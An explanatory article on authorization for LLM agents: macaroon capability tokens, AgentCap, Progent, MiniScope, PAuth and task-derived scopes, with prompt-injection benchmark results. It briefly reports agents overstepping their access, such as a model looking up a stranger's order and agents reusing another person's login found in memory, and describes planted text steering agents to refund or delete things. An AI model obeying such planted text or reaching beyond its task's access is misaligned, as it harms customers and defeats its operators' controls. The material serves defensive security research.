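Birgisson and colleagues designed the macaroon, a token whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove them. It consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a message with a secret key to produce a code that nobody can compute without the key. For a token limited to reading order 1041, the steps are

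s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "order = 1041")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "action = read")

Only the order server holds the secret K. Each signature becomes the key for the next one, and the token carries only the last. A holder of s₁ can therefore add "action = read" by computing s₂. Removing "order = 1041" would require s₀, which nobody can feasibly compute from s₁. Adding "order = 1042" wouldn't give access to that order, because the server requires every caveat to be true and no order has both numbers.

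Suppose Alice signs in and opens the help page for order 1041. The shop confirms that she owns the order and creates a macaroon that allows reading order 1041 for ten minutes. The tool's code keeps the macaroon and attaches it to the agent's requests. If the model writes 1042 instead, the order server recomputes the signatures and confirms that the token is genuine, but refuses the request because the caveat allows only order 1041. The server can do this without looking up who Alice is or who owns order 1042.

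The agent could also add a caveat that permits access only to the tracking status, then pass the job to a delivery company's agent without contacting the shop first. *CAPMAS* (2026), a system for delegation between agents, uses macaroons because OAuth token exchange requires a network request every time one agent delegates to another.

The shop still has to check ownership, but it now does so when it issues the token. If it issued a token for whatever order number the model requested, order 1042 would be as exposed as before. With a broader caveat such as "customer = Alice", the order server would also have to check ownership again by looking up whose order 1042 is.

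Macaroons are fast to verify, taking less than 0.4 milliseconds each in Birgisson and colleagues' prototypes. Their main technical drawback is that only the service that created a macaroon can verify it. Verification requires the secret key K, which the service can't safely share because anyone with K could rewrite the caveats.

### How AgentCap decides

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that sits between a language agent and its MCP tools. For each tool call, a policy engine decides whether to issue a capability token, and a gateway verifies the token before the tool runs.

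Each token specifies one agent, session, action, resource and declared intent, along with an expiry time and a number of permitted calls. It also records the agent's trust score, any prerequisites and forbidden combinations, and the audit entry that explains the decision. The engine signs all of this. The gateway then checks that the token is still valid, that calls remain, and that the agent, action and resource match the request.

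The engine issues a token only if the request passes seven checks, in this order:

1. AgentCap has not already cut the agent off for suspicious behavior.
2. The policy's catalog includes the tool.
3. Sensitive arguments come from an acceptable source.
4. The policy allows the declared intent for this tool.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds a token for every required earlier step in the session, such as reading the balance before sending money.
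7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination, such as access to private data together with a way to send it out.

The fourth check only prevents the agent from using a token for a purpose other than the one it declared. Because the agent declares its own intent, passing the check isn't evidence of good faith.

The trust score starts at 0.8 by default. Each refusal or suspicious result multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal result closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. After three bad results the score is about 0.27, and AgentCap cuts the agent off. This scoring handles attacks better than honest mistakes. The sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 to send money, so with the default settings one refusal would lower the score to 0.56, and the agent would need about 79 normal results before it could pay anyone again. Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings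 and found that AgentCap never blocked a legitimate request, but each trial included only one such request.

### Where an argument came from

The third check tracks provenance, meaning the source of each value. A policy author marks sources as trusted or untrusted. Trusted sources include the user's task and selected fields from the company's systems, while free text from documents and tool results is untrusted. The policy author also lists sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. AgentCap rejects a sensitive argument if only untrusted sources support it. If the user asks to pay Bob, the agent can pay Bob even when a document also mentions him, but it can't pay someone who appears only in the document.

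Applied to order numbers, this rule would stop the agent from using a stranger's number found only in a support ticket or a planted email. But the rule doesn't check whose order a number identifies. It would accept any number the customer typed, because that number comes from the user's task, even if the customer made a typo or deliberately requested someone else's order. Suresh and Gao also leave tracking through long-term memory to future work, so the published system doesn't cover identifiers that an agent remembers from another user's session.

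### Delegation that can only narrow

An agent can pass some of its authority to another agent in the same session. Let a be the action, r the resource, b the number of calls, e the expiry time and d the number of further times that an agent may delegate the token. The new token, marked with a prime, must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

The second agent can therefore do nothing that the first could not. The chain also has to end, because d falls at every step. The gateway verifies the whole chain each time, including whether anyone has revoked a token in it.

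The condition r′ = r also prevents an agent from delegating access to only part of a resource. With macaroons, an agent could hold a token for all of Alice's orders and give a helper access to order 1041 alone. Under AgentCap's published rule, an agent with a token for "orders" can delegate only a token for "orders".

Limits on individual tokens don't control the total either. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others, each of which may also buy one. The two delegates each stay within their own limit but together buy two items. AgentCap's inequalities compare a token only with its parent, so they would not detect this unless the gateway also kept a shared count. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) likewise treats a shared balance as a separate problem from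 narrowing permissions. Zhou and Zhang recommend reserving part of the shared limit before each purchase, in a single step that two agents can't complete at the same time.

### What the evaluation found

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two benchmarks for prompt injection. They took 97 ordinary tasks and 949 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They also took 1,054 attacks from *InjecAgent* (2024) and built 51 attack-free cases from it.

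| Benchmark and model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, unprotected | Tasks completed under attack, AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

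Task completion under attack never fell by more than 4.18 percentage points. The largest drop occurred without an attack, when GPT-5.4's completion rate on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks fell by 7.2 points, or about 7 tasks. The delay was negligible, with a median under 0.2 milliseconds for every step that Suresh and Gao timed.

Three kinds of attack still worked on GPT-4o. Some aimed only to change what the agent wrote in its reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Some used an argument that the policy didn't list as sensitive, and others got a value in through a field that the policy hadn't marked as untrusted. Suresh and Gao finalized the policies before the runs, so these gaps were presumably still open when they tested GPT-5.4. If so, the zeros reflect both what AgentCap blocked and how that model behaved.

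Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two in completed tasks may be due to chance. Suresh and Gao wrote the policies themselves, using the tools' descriptions and the benchmarks' user tasks, but a real company can't read its customers' requests in advance. They included no rules that matched particular attacks. None of the attackers adapted to AgentCap's refusals, and Suresh and Gao list such tests as future work.

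The same advantage affects their comparison with Progent, a system in which a language model writes the rules for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attacks succeeded at similar rates against both systems, but AgentCap completed 78.35% of ordinary tasks and Progent 68.04%. Under attack, AgentCap completed 74.88% and Progent 59.64%. Suresh and Gao attribute the gap to Progent's rules, which often blocked legitimate values that the model had not foreseen. Some of the gap probably arises because researchers wrote AgentCap's rules carefully, while a model wrote Progent's on the spot.

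### Does any of this test another customer's order?

Neither benchmark tests tenant crossing. AgentDojo gives the agent one user's inbox, calendar, files or bank account, and the attacks turn the agent against that user, for example by having it send the user's money to the attacker. *InjecAgent* sorts its attacks into those that harm the user directly and those that steal the user's data. An ownership check would approve nearly all of these actions, because the account and the emails belong to the user. AgentCap's results therefore show that it can block misuse of a user's own access, which ownership checks can't do, but they don't measure how well it keeps customers apart.

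The sample policy suggests that it would not do so without further work. The policy's payment rule names the resource "bank_account/transfers", which is a class of objects. A shop that followed this pattern would write a rule for "orders". Alice's agent would receive a valid token for reading orders, and the gateway would accept it with a request for order 1042 because the action and resource match. If Alice had typed the number herself, the provenance rule would not block the request either.

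AgentCap binds tokens to sessions, and in controlled tests it rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or use it in an unrelated session. This binding prevents an agent from using Bob's tokens in Alice's session, but not from using Alice's own token on Bob's order.

A policy author could name "orders/1041" as the resource, but the published policy language accepts only fixed text there, with no placeholder for the current customer. The shop would need a separate rule for every order or an extension to the language. Zhou and Zhang describe the general problem: a credential can omit a limit the user set. For example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system issues a credential for sending mail that doesn't restrict the recipient, so the mail service correctly accepts it for a message to Bob.

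Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, come closer to measuring access to individual objects. They simulated an environment with 8,100 combinations of a tool and a resource, and gave an attacker control of one helper agent. When agents shared a broad token, the helper could reach all 8,100 combinations. When a broker issued a narrow token for each job, the helper could reach an average of 1.5 across 2,000 random scenarios. The tokens listed exactly what each job needed, so the low number follows from the design. The simulation shows how much a correct token limits the damage, but not how often a real system would issue one. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product.

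A direct test would take little work. Someone could repeat fissible's shop experiment with a token for order 1041 in place of the ownership check. In the original experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 looked up a stranger's order every time.

### Stolen tokens

Agents create new places for tokens to leak, such as the model's context, chat logs and shared memory. In the experiment by So and colleagues, agents readily used another person's login when memory contained no alternative. A token for Bob's order in that memory would be just as dangerous, since a server that relies on the token alone would accept it from Alice's agent.

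The simplest protection is to keep tokens out of the model's input and let the tool's code attach them. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes holding the keys in a separate module that returns only signed results, so the model never has a key to reveal.

An issuer can also bind a token to its holder. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker that ties each token to the identity of one running program, so a copy fails when another program presents it. They confirmed that this protection ends if the attacker can also present the first program's identity. Binding also doesn't help when an attacker steers the agent that legitimately holds the token.

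Narrow tokens limit the loss in both cases. A thief with the shop's service key can read every order until someone notices, but a stolen ten-minute token for order 1041 exposes only that order for ten minutes.

### Taking access back

Like a login token, a capability token can remain valid after the permission behind it ends. If Alice lets a friend track order 1041 and then changes her mind, the friend's token may still work because the server relies on the shop's earlier decision.

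Birgisson and colleagues suggest short lifetimes, lists of canceled tokens, and caveats that require fresh proof from another service. For example, a macaroon could require recent confirmation that the friend still has Alice's permission. A server that consults a list or another service on every request loses much of the benefit of a token it can verify alone, while very short lifetimes mean issuing tokens more often. AgentCap uses both a revocation check and short lifetimes, such as 30 seconds for payments in the sample policy.

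Revocation can also come too late to stop a purchase. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's token doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted, and after a timeout it may be unclear whether the purchase went through. They recommend recording the unresolved request and counting the item as possibly bought.

### Orders the agent finds along the way

The shop could issue a token for order 1041 in advance because Alice opened that order's page. If she asks about "the lamp I bought in spring", the shop can't know which order needs a token until the agent has searched. Requests like this are probably common. *AutoDojo* (2026) classifies 11 of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks as "Param-open", which suggests that the agent has to find some of the values as it works.

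The order server could return a token with each search result. The search would cover only Alice's orders, and the agent would use the lamp order's token in its next call. This is close to Hardy's idea, because the agent receives the name and the authority together. It also guards against copying errors, since a token with a wrong character fails. But the search must return the right orders. If it returned Bob's by mistake, it would also give the agent the tokens to open them.

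In *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the server that produces a value signs it together with a record of how it was produced. Another server can then verify that an amount or account number came from the expected source, without trusting the agent that carried it. The signature doesn't establish who owns the object, so the server that signs an order number would still have to check whose order it is.

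Zhou and Zhang propose authorizing a limited search first and treating any wider access as a separate request. In the shop, Alice's login could permit a search of her own orders, and the server could wait to issue a cancellation token until she confirms which order she means.

### What existing APIs would need

AgentCap's wrapper lets a company leave its tools unchanged. But the order server behind them still accepts the shop's service key, so anything that bypasses the wrapper, such as a forgotten script or another application, has the same access as before. To prevent this, developers have to make the server require tokens at every endpoint, and they can forget an endpoint just as they can forget an ownership check.

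Standards offer little help so far. Madden (2024) cites the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons, though they can work with OAuth by carrying its usual limits as caveats. Biscuit, a similar token, uses public-key signatures, so services can verify it without sharing a secret. But *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, notes that separate Biscuit deployments can't work together. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, the July 2026 version of MCP's authorization rules doesn't require permissions to narrow when one agent delegates to another.

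Hardy warned in 1988 that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. A shop with one agent and one order server risks that outcome, because a database query filtered by customer would protect order 1042 with far less new code. Tokens are more useful when the shop's agent passes work to a delivery company's agent, which has no login session for Alice and no access to the shop's ownership records. A token for order 1041 lets the delivery company's agent do its job without the shop's service key.

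## Can an agent's permissions be derived from its task?

A token for order 1041 protects other orders only if somebody decides beforehand that the job needs only order 1041. An ownership check alone would let a support employee's agent refund order 1042 instead, because support staff may open every customer's orders. Limiting the session to one customer still leaves that customer's other orders open to a mistaken refund.

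A task-derived scope is a set of permissions that a system works out from the current task and limits to what that task needs. The system would refuse any request outside that scope.

### Least privilege for one refund

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. They also held that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), which quotes both principles, says that coding agents routinely start from the opposite default, with all the files, credentials and network access of the person who installed them.

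A general-purpose agent does a different job for each request, so permissions broad enough for all its jobs are too broad for any one of them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an agent connected to GitHub with a common type of token. The agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarize one repository's open issues, it needs two read-only tools in that repository.

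For the task "refund order 1041", a system could derive the permissions like this:

1. It takes the task from a source the agent can't alter, such as the employee's signed-in request.
2. It selects the tools, here the order lookup and the refund tool.
3. It restricts both tools to one object, order 1041.
4. It limits the action to one refund, no larger than the amount the database shows the customer paid.
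5. It sets an end, such as when the refund succeeds or after 15 minutes.
6. Code outside the model compares every call with these limits and refuses anything else.

The fifth step needs its own mechanism. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from keeping an agent's privileges minimal over time. An agent can make only proper calls and still hold a refund permission long after the refund.

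Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested what such a scope achieves when it is correct. In 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, retrieved text contained an instruction to do something outside the agent's task. To separate the model's error from its effect, Hagverdiyev recorded each request from five small open models, then submitted the identical request once with a broad token and again with tokens limited to the task's actions and resources.

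The models chose an action outside the task 2,054 times. The broad token let 1,649 of these actions succeed, and they made up 8.9% to 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model. The scoped tokens let none succeed and blocked none of the roughly 2,460 requests that the tasks permitted. This shows that correct scopes work, but people wrote them by hand for each scenario, so it doesn't show that a system can derive them.

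### Who writes the scope?

An operator can write the rules beforehand, as with ScopeGate. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a layered version in which the data owner's policy sets the maximum permissions, and a policy for a particular agent can narrow them but never widen them. Text that misleads the model can't change these rules. But the operator can't know in advance which order a refund will concern, so a fixed rule can cap refunds at $200 but can't restrict the agent to order 1041.

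The application often knows which order a task concerns. If an employee has opened a support ticket linked to order 1041, ordinary code can copy the number from the ticket into a template that permits one lookup and one refund for that order. In *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents, the application similarly installs rules for a signed-in user's task, and a monitor checks each call the agent proposes. The monitor can't enforce a requirement that the rules leave out. The ticket must also be linked to the right order. If a customer typed the order number into a web form, the shop has to check that the order belongs to that customer before relying on the number.

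Templates cover only the jobs that developers foresaw. For other jobs, a language model can write the rules from the user's request, but it may get them wrong.

A system can combine these sources. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes ceilings for each role, a classifier that reads the task's context, and a list of forbidden combinations. The safest way to combine them is to permit only what every source allows:

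Permitted calls = Rights(user) ∩ Ceiling(operator) ∩ Scope(task)

If an agent's permissions are also limited to what the user and operator have authority to allow, a mistake in the task's scope can block useful work or leave too much open, but it can't give the agent anything beyond that limit. The limit is still necessary because, if a customer types "refund order 1042", a scope derived from that sentence will include order 1042 whoever owns it.

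### Tools, values or objects

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, derive permissions from the OAuth scopes that services already offer. These overlap: 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations are available through more than one branch of its permissions. MiniScope first arranges a service's scopes in a hierarchy, with broader ones above those whose operations they include. The agent then submits its plan, and a solver chooses the cheapest set of scopes that covers it:

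minimize Σ cost(v) × x_v, so that at least one chosen scope covers each planned call.

Here x_v is 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 otherwise, and the cost is the number of operations the scope permits. The user can refuse the result or approve it once, for the session, or permanently.

MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time on invented requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. When language models that are now old chose the scopes instead, three commercial models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and two open models in 20–34%. Zhu and colleagues also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough.

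MiniScope would not protect order 1042, because it restricts which groups of tools an agent can use, not the values the agent passes to them. An agent with permission to issue refunds could refund any order. Zhu and colleagues chose broad permissions to avoid asking users more detailed questions, and they suggest reading the target from the agent's plan as an optional extension.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits argument values as well as tools, so a rule can allow a refund only when the order number is 1041. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. Ordinary code then blocks any call that no rule allows.

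The model can propose a new policy as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a solver checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If the new policy P′ allows nothing that P did not, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, the software automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. These results therefore reflect how well the model wrote its policies, not how well the approval rule works. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone, with no updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%, so it accounted for most of the benefit. With careful human review of the first policy and every expansion, the rate was zero.

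PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, goes further by having each server work out the exact call it should receive. The server's own model translates the user's signed request into restricted code, and fixed software derives the expected values from that code. If the task is to pay a quarter of a $400 balance, the bank accepts a payment of $100 to the right account and refers anything else to the user.

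PAuth stopped all 634 calls that departed from their tasks. All 100 tasks ran without a permission prompt when they were fully specified, but only 71 did with their original wording. The other 29 left values vague or referred to a file for them.

| System | Source of the scope | Limits tools? | Limits argument values? | Limits individual objects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | A solver, from the agent's plan, with the user's approval | Yes, in groups | No | No |
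| Progent | A model, from the user's request | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a rule restricts the identifier |
| PAuth | Each server's model, from the signed request | Yes | Yes, including calculated values | Yes, if the task determines the identifier |
| Hagverdiyev's test | People, for each scenario | Yes | No | Yes |

Progent's and PAuth's main tests build on AgentDojo, so, like AgentCap's, they don't measure crossings between customers.

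### The circularity objection

Mellafe Zuvic calls it circular for a model to write, expand or discover the scope of its own calls. Suppose an agent tries to refund order 1042 because of planted text. If the same model also decides which orders the task needs, the text can cause it to add 1042 to the list. The refund then passes the check, because the planted text has corrupted both the call and the list.

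MiniScope is partly open to this objection because the plan comes from the untrusted agent. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an email contains an instruction to delete a message. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and the solver correctly computes the larger permission the new plan requires, so only the user's refusal stops the deletion.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is to bar model output from contributing to a policy, directly or indirectly, at any stage, even when an operator prepares the rules offline. This would also exclude the first policies in Progent and PAuth.

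The usual reply is that if a model writes the scope from a trusted request before it reads any emails, tickets or tool results, text in those sources can't influence the scope. Progent generates its first policy this way. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does the same for coding agents, making a predicted scope the upper limit on the agent's permissions for the whole task before the model can read text from the repository.

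This reply works against text that arrives after the request, but it assumes the request itself is trustworthy. Zhu and colleagues don't, because users paste in material from elsewhere. An employee might write "deal with this" above a customer's email, which puts the customer's words into the request. With a customer-facing agent, the person making the request may be the attacker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise warns that someone could manipulate a prompt to request a broader scope than the user intended.

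Updates are harder to defend because they exist to take in new, possibly hostile information. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text could lead Progent to relax its rules. Progent's solver now catches any such relaxation, but a person can still approve it by mistake.

Mellafe Zuvic's rule therefore seems right for widening a scope but too strict for the first draft. A model that has read only a trusted request can still misunderstand it, but if the user's rights and the operator's ceiling also apply, the mistake can't grant access beyond them. Those limits may still be broad for a support employee with access to every order, so the shop should take the order number from the ticket whenever there is one.

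### Refunding everyone affected by an outage

Suppose the employee writes "refund everyone affected by yesterday's outage". Nobody has a list of the affected orders yet, so a scope written before the agent reads anything must either leave out refunds or allow them without specifying which orders.

With Progent, the first policy could allow only searches. Refunding the affected orders would then require expanding the policy, which the employee could approve as one list or as hundreds of separate requests. Or the first policy could allow refunds on any order, and the model could narrow it once the search results arrived. But the solver checks only whether the new set of allowed orders is smaller, so it would accept the change even if a planted note made the model narrow "any order" to the wrong 20 orders.

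PAuth can handle a single object that becomes known only during the task. In one test, the user asked to refund $10 that a friend had just sent, without giving the friend's account number. The bank's server accepted only the sender recorded in its own signed transaction data. But PAuth's restricted code has no loops, so the model has to write out each repeated step, which it can't do without knowing how many orders there are. The agent could find the orders first and then submit a second task that lists them for the employee to confirm.

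A better solution is to fix the rule for choosing orders before the agent knows which orders it will select. For example:

O = {orders placed between 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. yesterday whose payment record shows the outage error}

Ordinary code runs this query and saves the result. The employee checks the rule, the number of orders and the total amount. The agent then receives permission to refund each order in O once, up to the amount paid. Nothing the agent reads afterwards can add an order. A model could draft the query, provided it does so before reading customers' messages and the employee reviews it.

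This works only if the query relies on fields that outsiders can't write. *Agenra* allows applications to define trusted lookup rules but warns that a trusted retrieval tool can return text an attacker wrote. If complaints are the only evidence of who was affected, anyone can get on the list by complaining. A person then has to judge the claims, or the shop has to accept some false ones and cap the total.

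Coding agents face the same difficulty more often. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from the developer's task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test isn't also allowed to change the release process. It adds that runtime policy checks have not been tested in software repositories, where documentation often contains real commands the agent needs.

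### Narrow scopes and tired reviewers

A scope can also be too narrow. The rules for refunding order 1041 might omit the payment record that the refund tool needs to read first. The agent then fails or asks for more access. Suresh and Gao compared Progent with AgentCap and attributed Progent's lower completion rate mainly to this kind of error.

The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when necessary, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). The user therefore gets a permission request when the initial scope is too narrow. In Progent's tests, 6% of policy updates needed approval, but a task can involve several updates. If each task had five updates, each with an independent 6% chance of needing approval, about 27% of tasks would interrupt the user at least once. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, MiniScope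 asked for confirmation at rates from 18% to 60%, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, according to the software vendor Hyrax, which relays Anthropic's figures. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the comparison to support its automatic reviewer, which blocked 89%, but the decline among human testers fits the approval fatigue it had described earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

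Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the *plans* they see. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security, but the contrast suggests that people examine one large proposal more closely than a stream of small ones. For the outage refunds, one review of the query and the total would probably catch more mistakes than 300 separate prompts.

Parkinson and colleagues propose charging an agent for extra access. The agent would start with a small set of permissions and borrow more from a limited budget, at a price that rises with the power of the permission and with repeated requests. Borrowed permissions would expire automatically, and the agent could see the price of each option when planning. This might discourage agents from requesting more access than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test in which 6 of 11 agents chose an overly powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.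 They have not yet tested their proposal, and a model has no built-in reason to save its budget.

### Effects beyond the approved action

Even a carefully read approval may not cover all of a command's effects. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Approval Laundering*, studied coding agents whose approval records correctly named a command but left out some of its effects. In one case, a user approved installing a software package, and the installation ran a further script that wrote a file. No attacker was involved, but someone who controls such a script could hide a harmful effect the same way.

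Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with what actually happened. Taken literally, 40 records omitted at least one type of effect that occurred. The number fell to 17 when they also counted effects that such commands normally have, and to 13 when they used project information available before the approval. They also proved that if an acceptable action and an unacceptable one are identical in the information available to the policy, no rule based only on that information can reliably allow one and stop the other.

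In 17 workflows that Zhang and colleagues set aside for testing, predicting the effects and adding them to the record reduced the number of omitted effects from 10 to 3. But the policy then requested another approval in 17 of 18 cases. A stricter rule for when to ask reduced this to 7 of 18, but it failed to ask in 2 of the 7 cases where the original record had omitted an effect.

These figures come from coding agents, but a shop's tools can have hidden effects too. Refunding order 1041 might automatically cancel a linked gift order that belongs to someone else. A scope that names order 1041 would allow the refund, so the code that cancels the second order needs its own authorization check.
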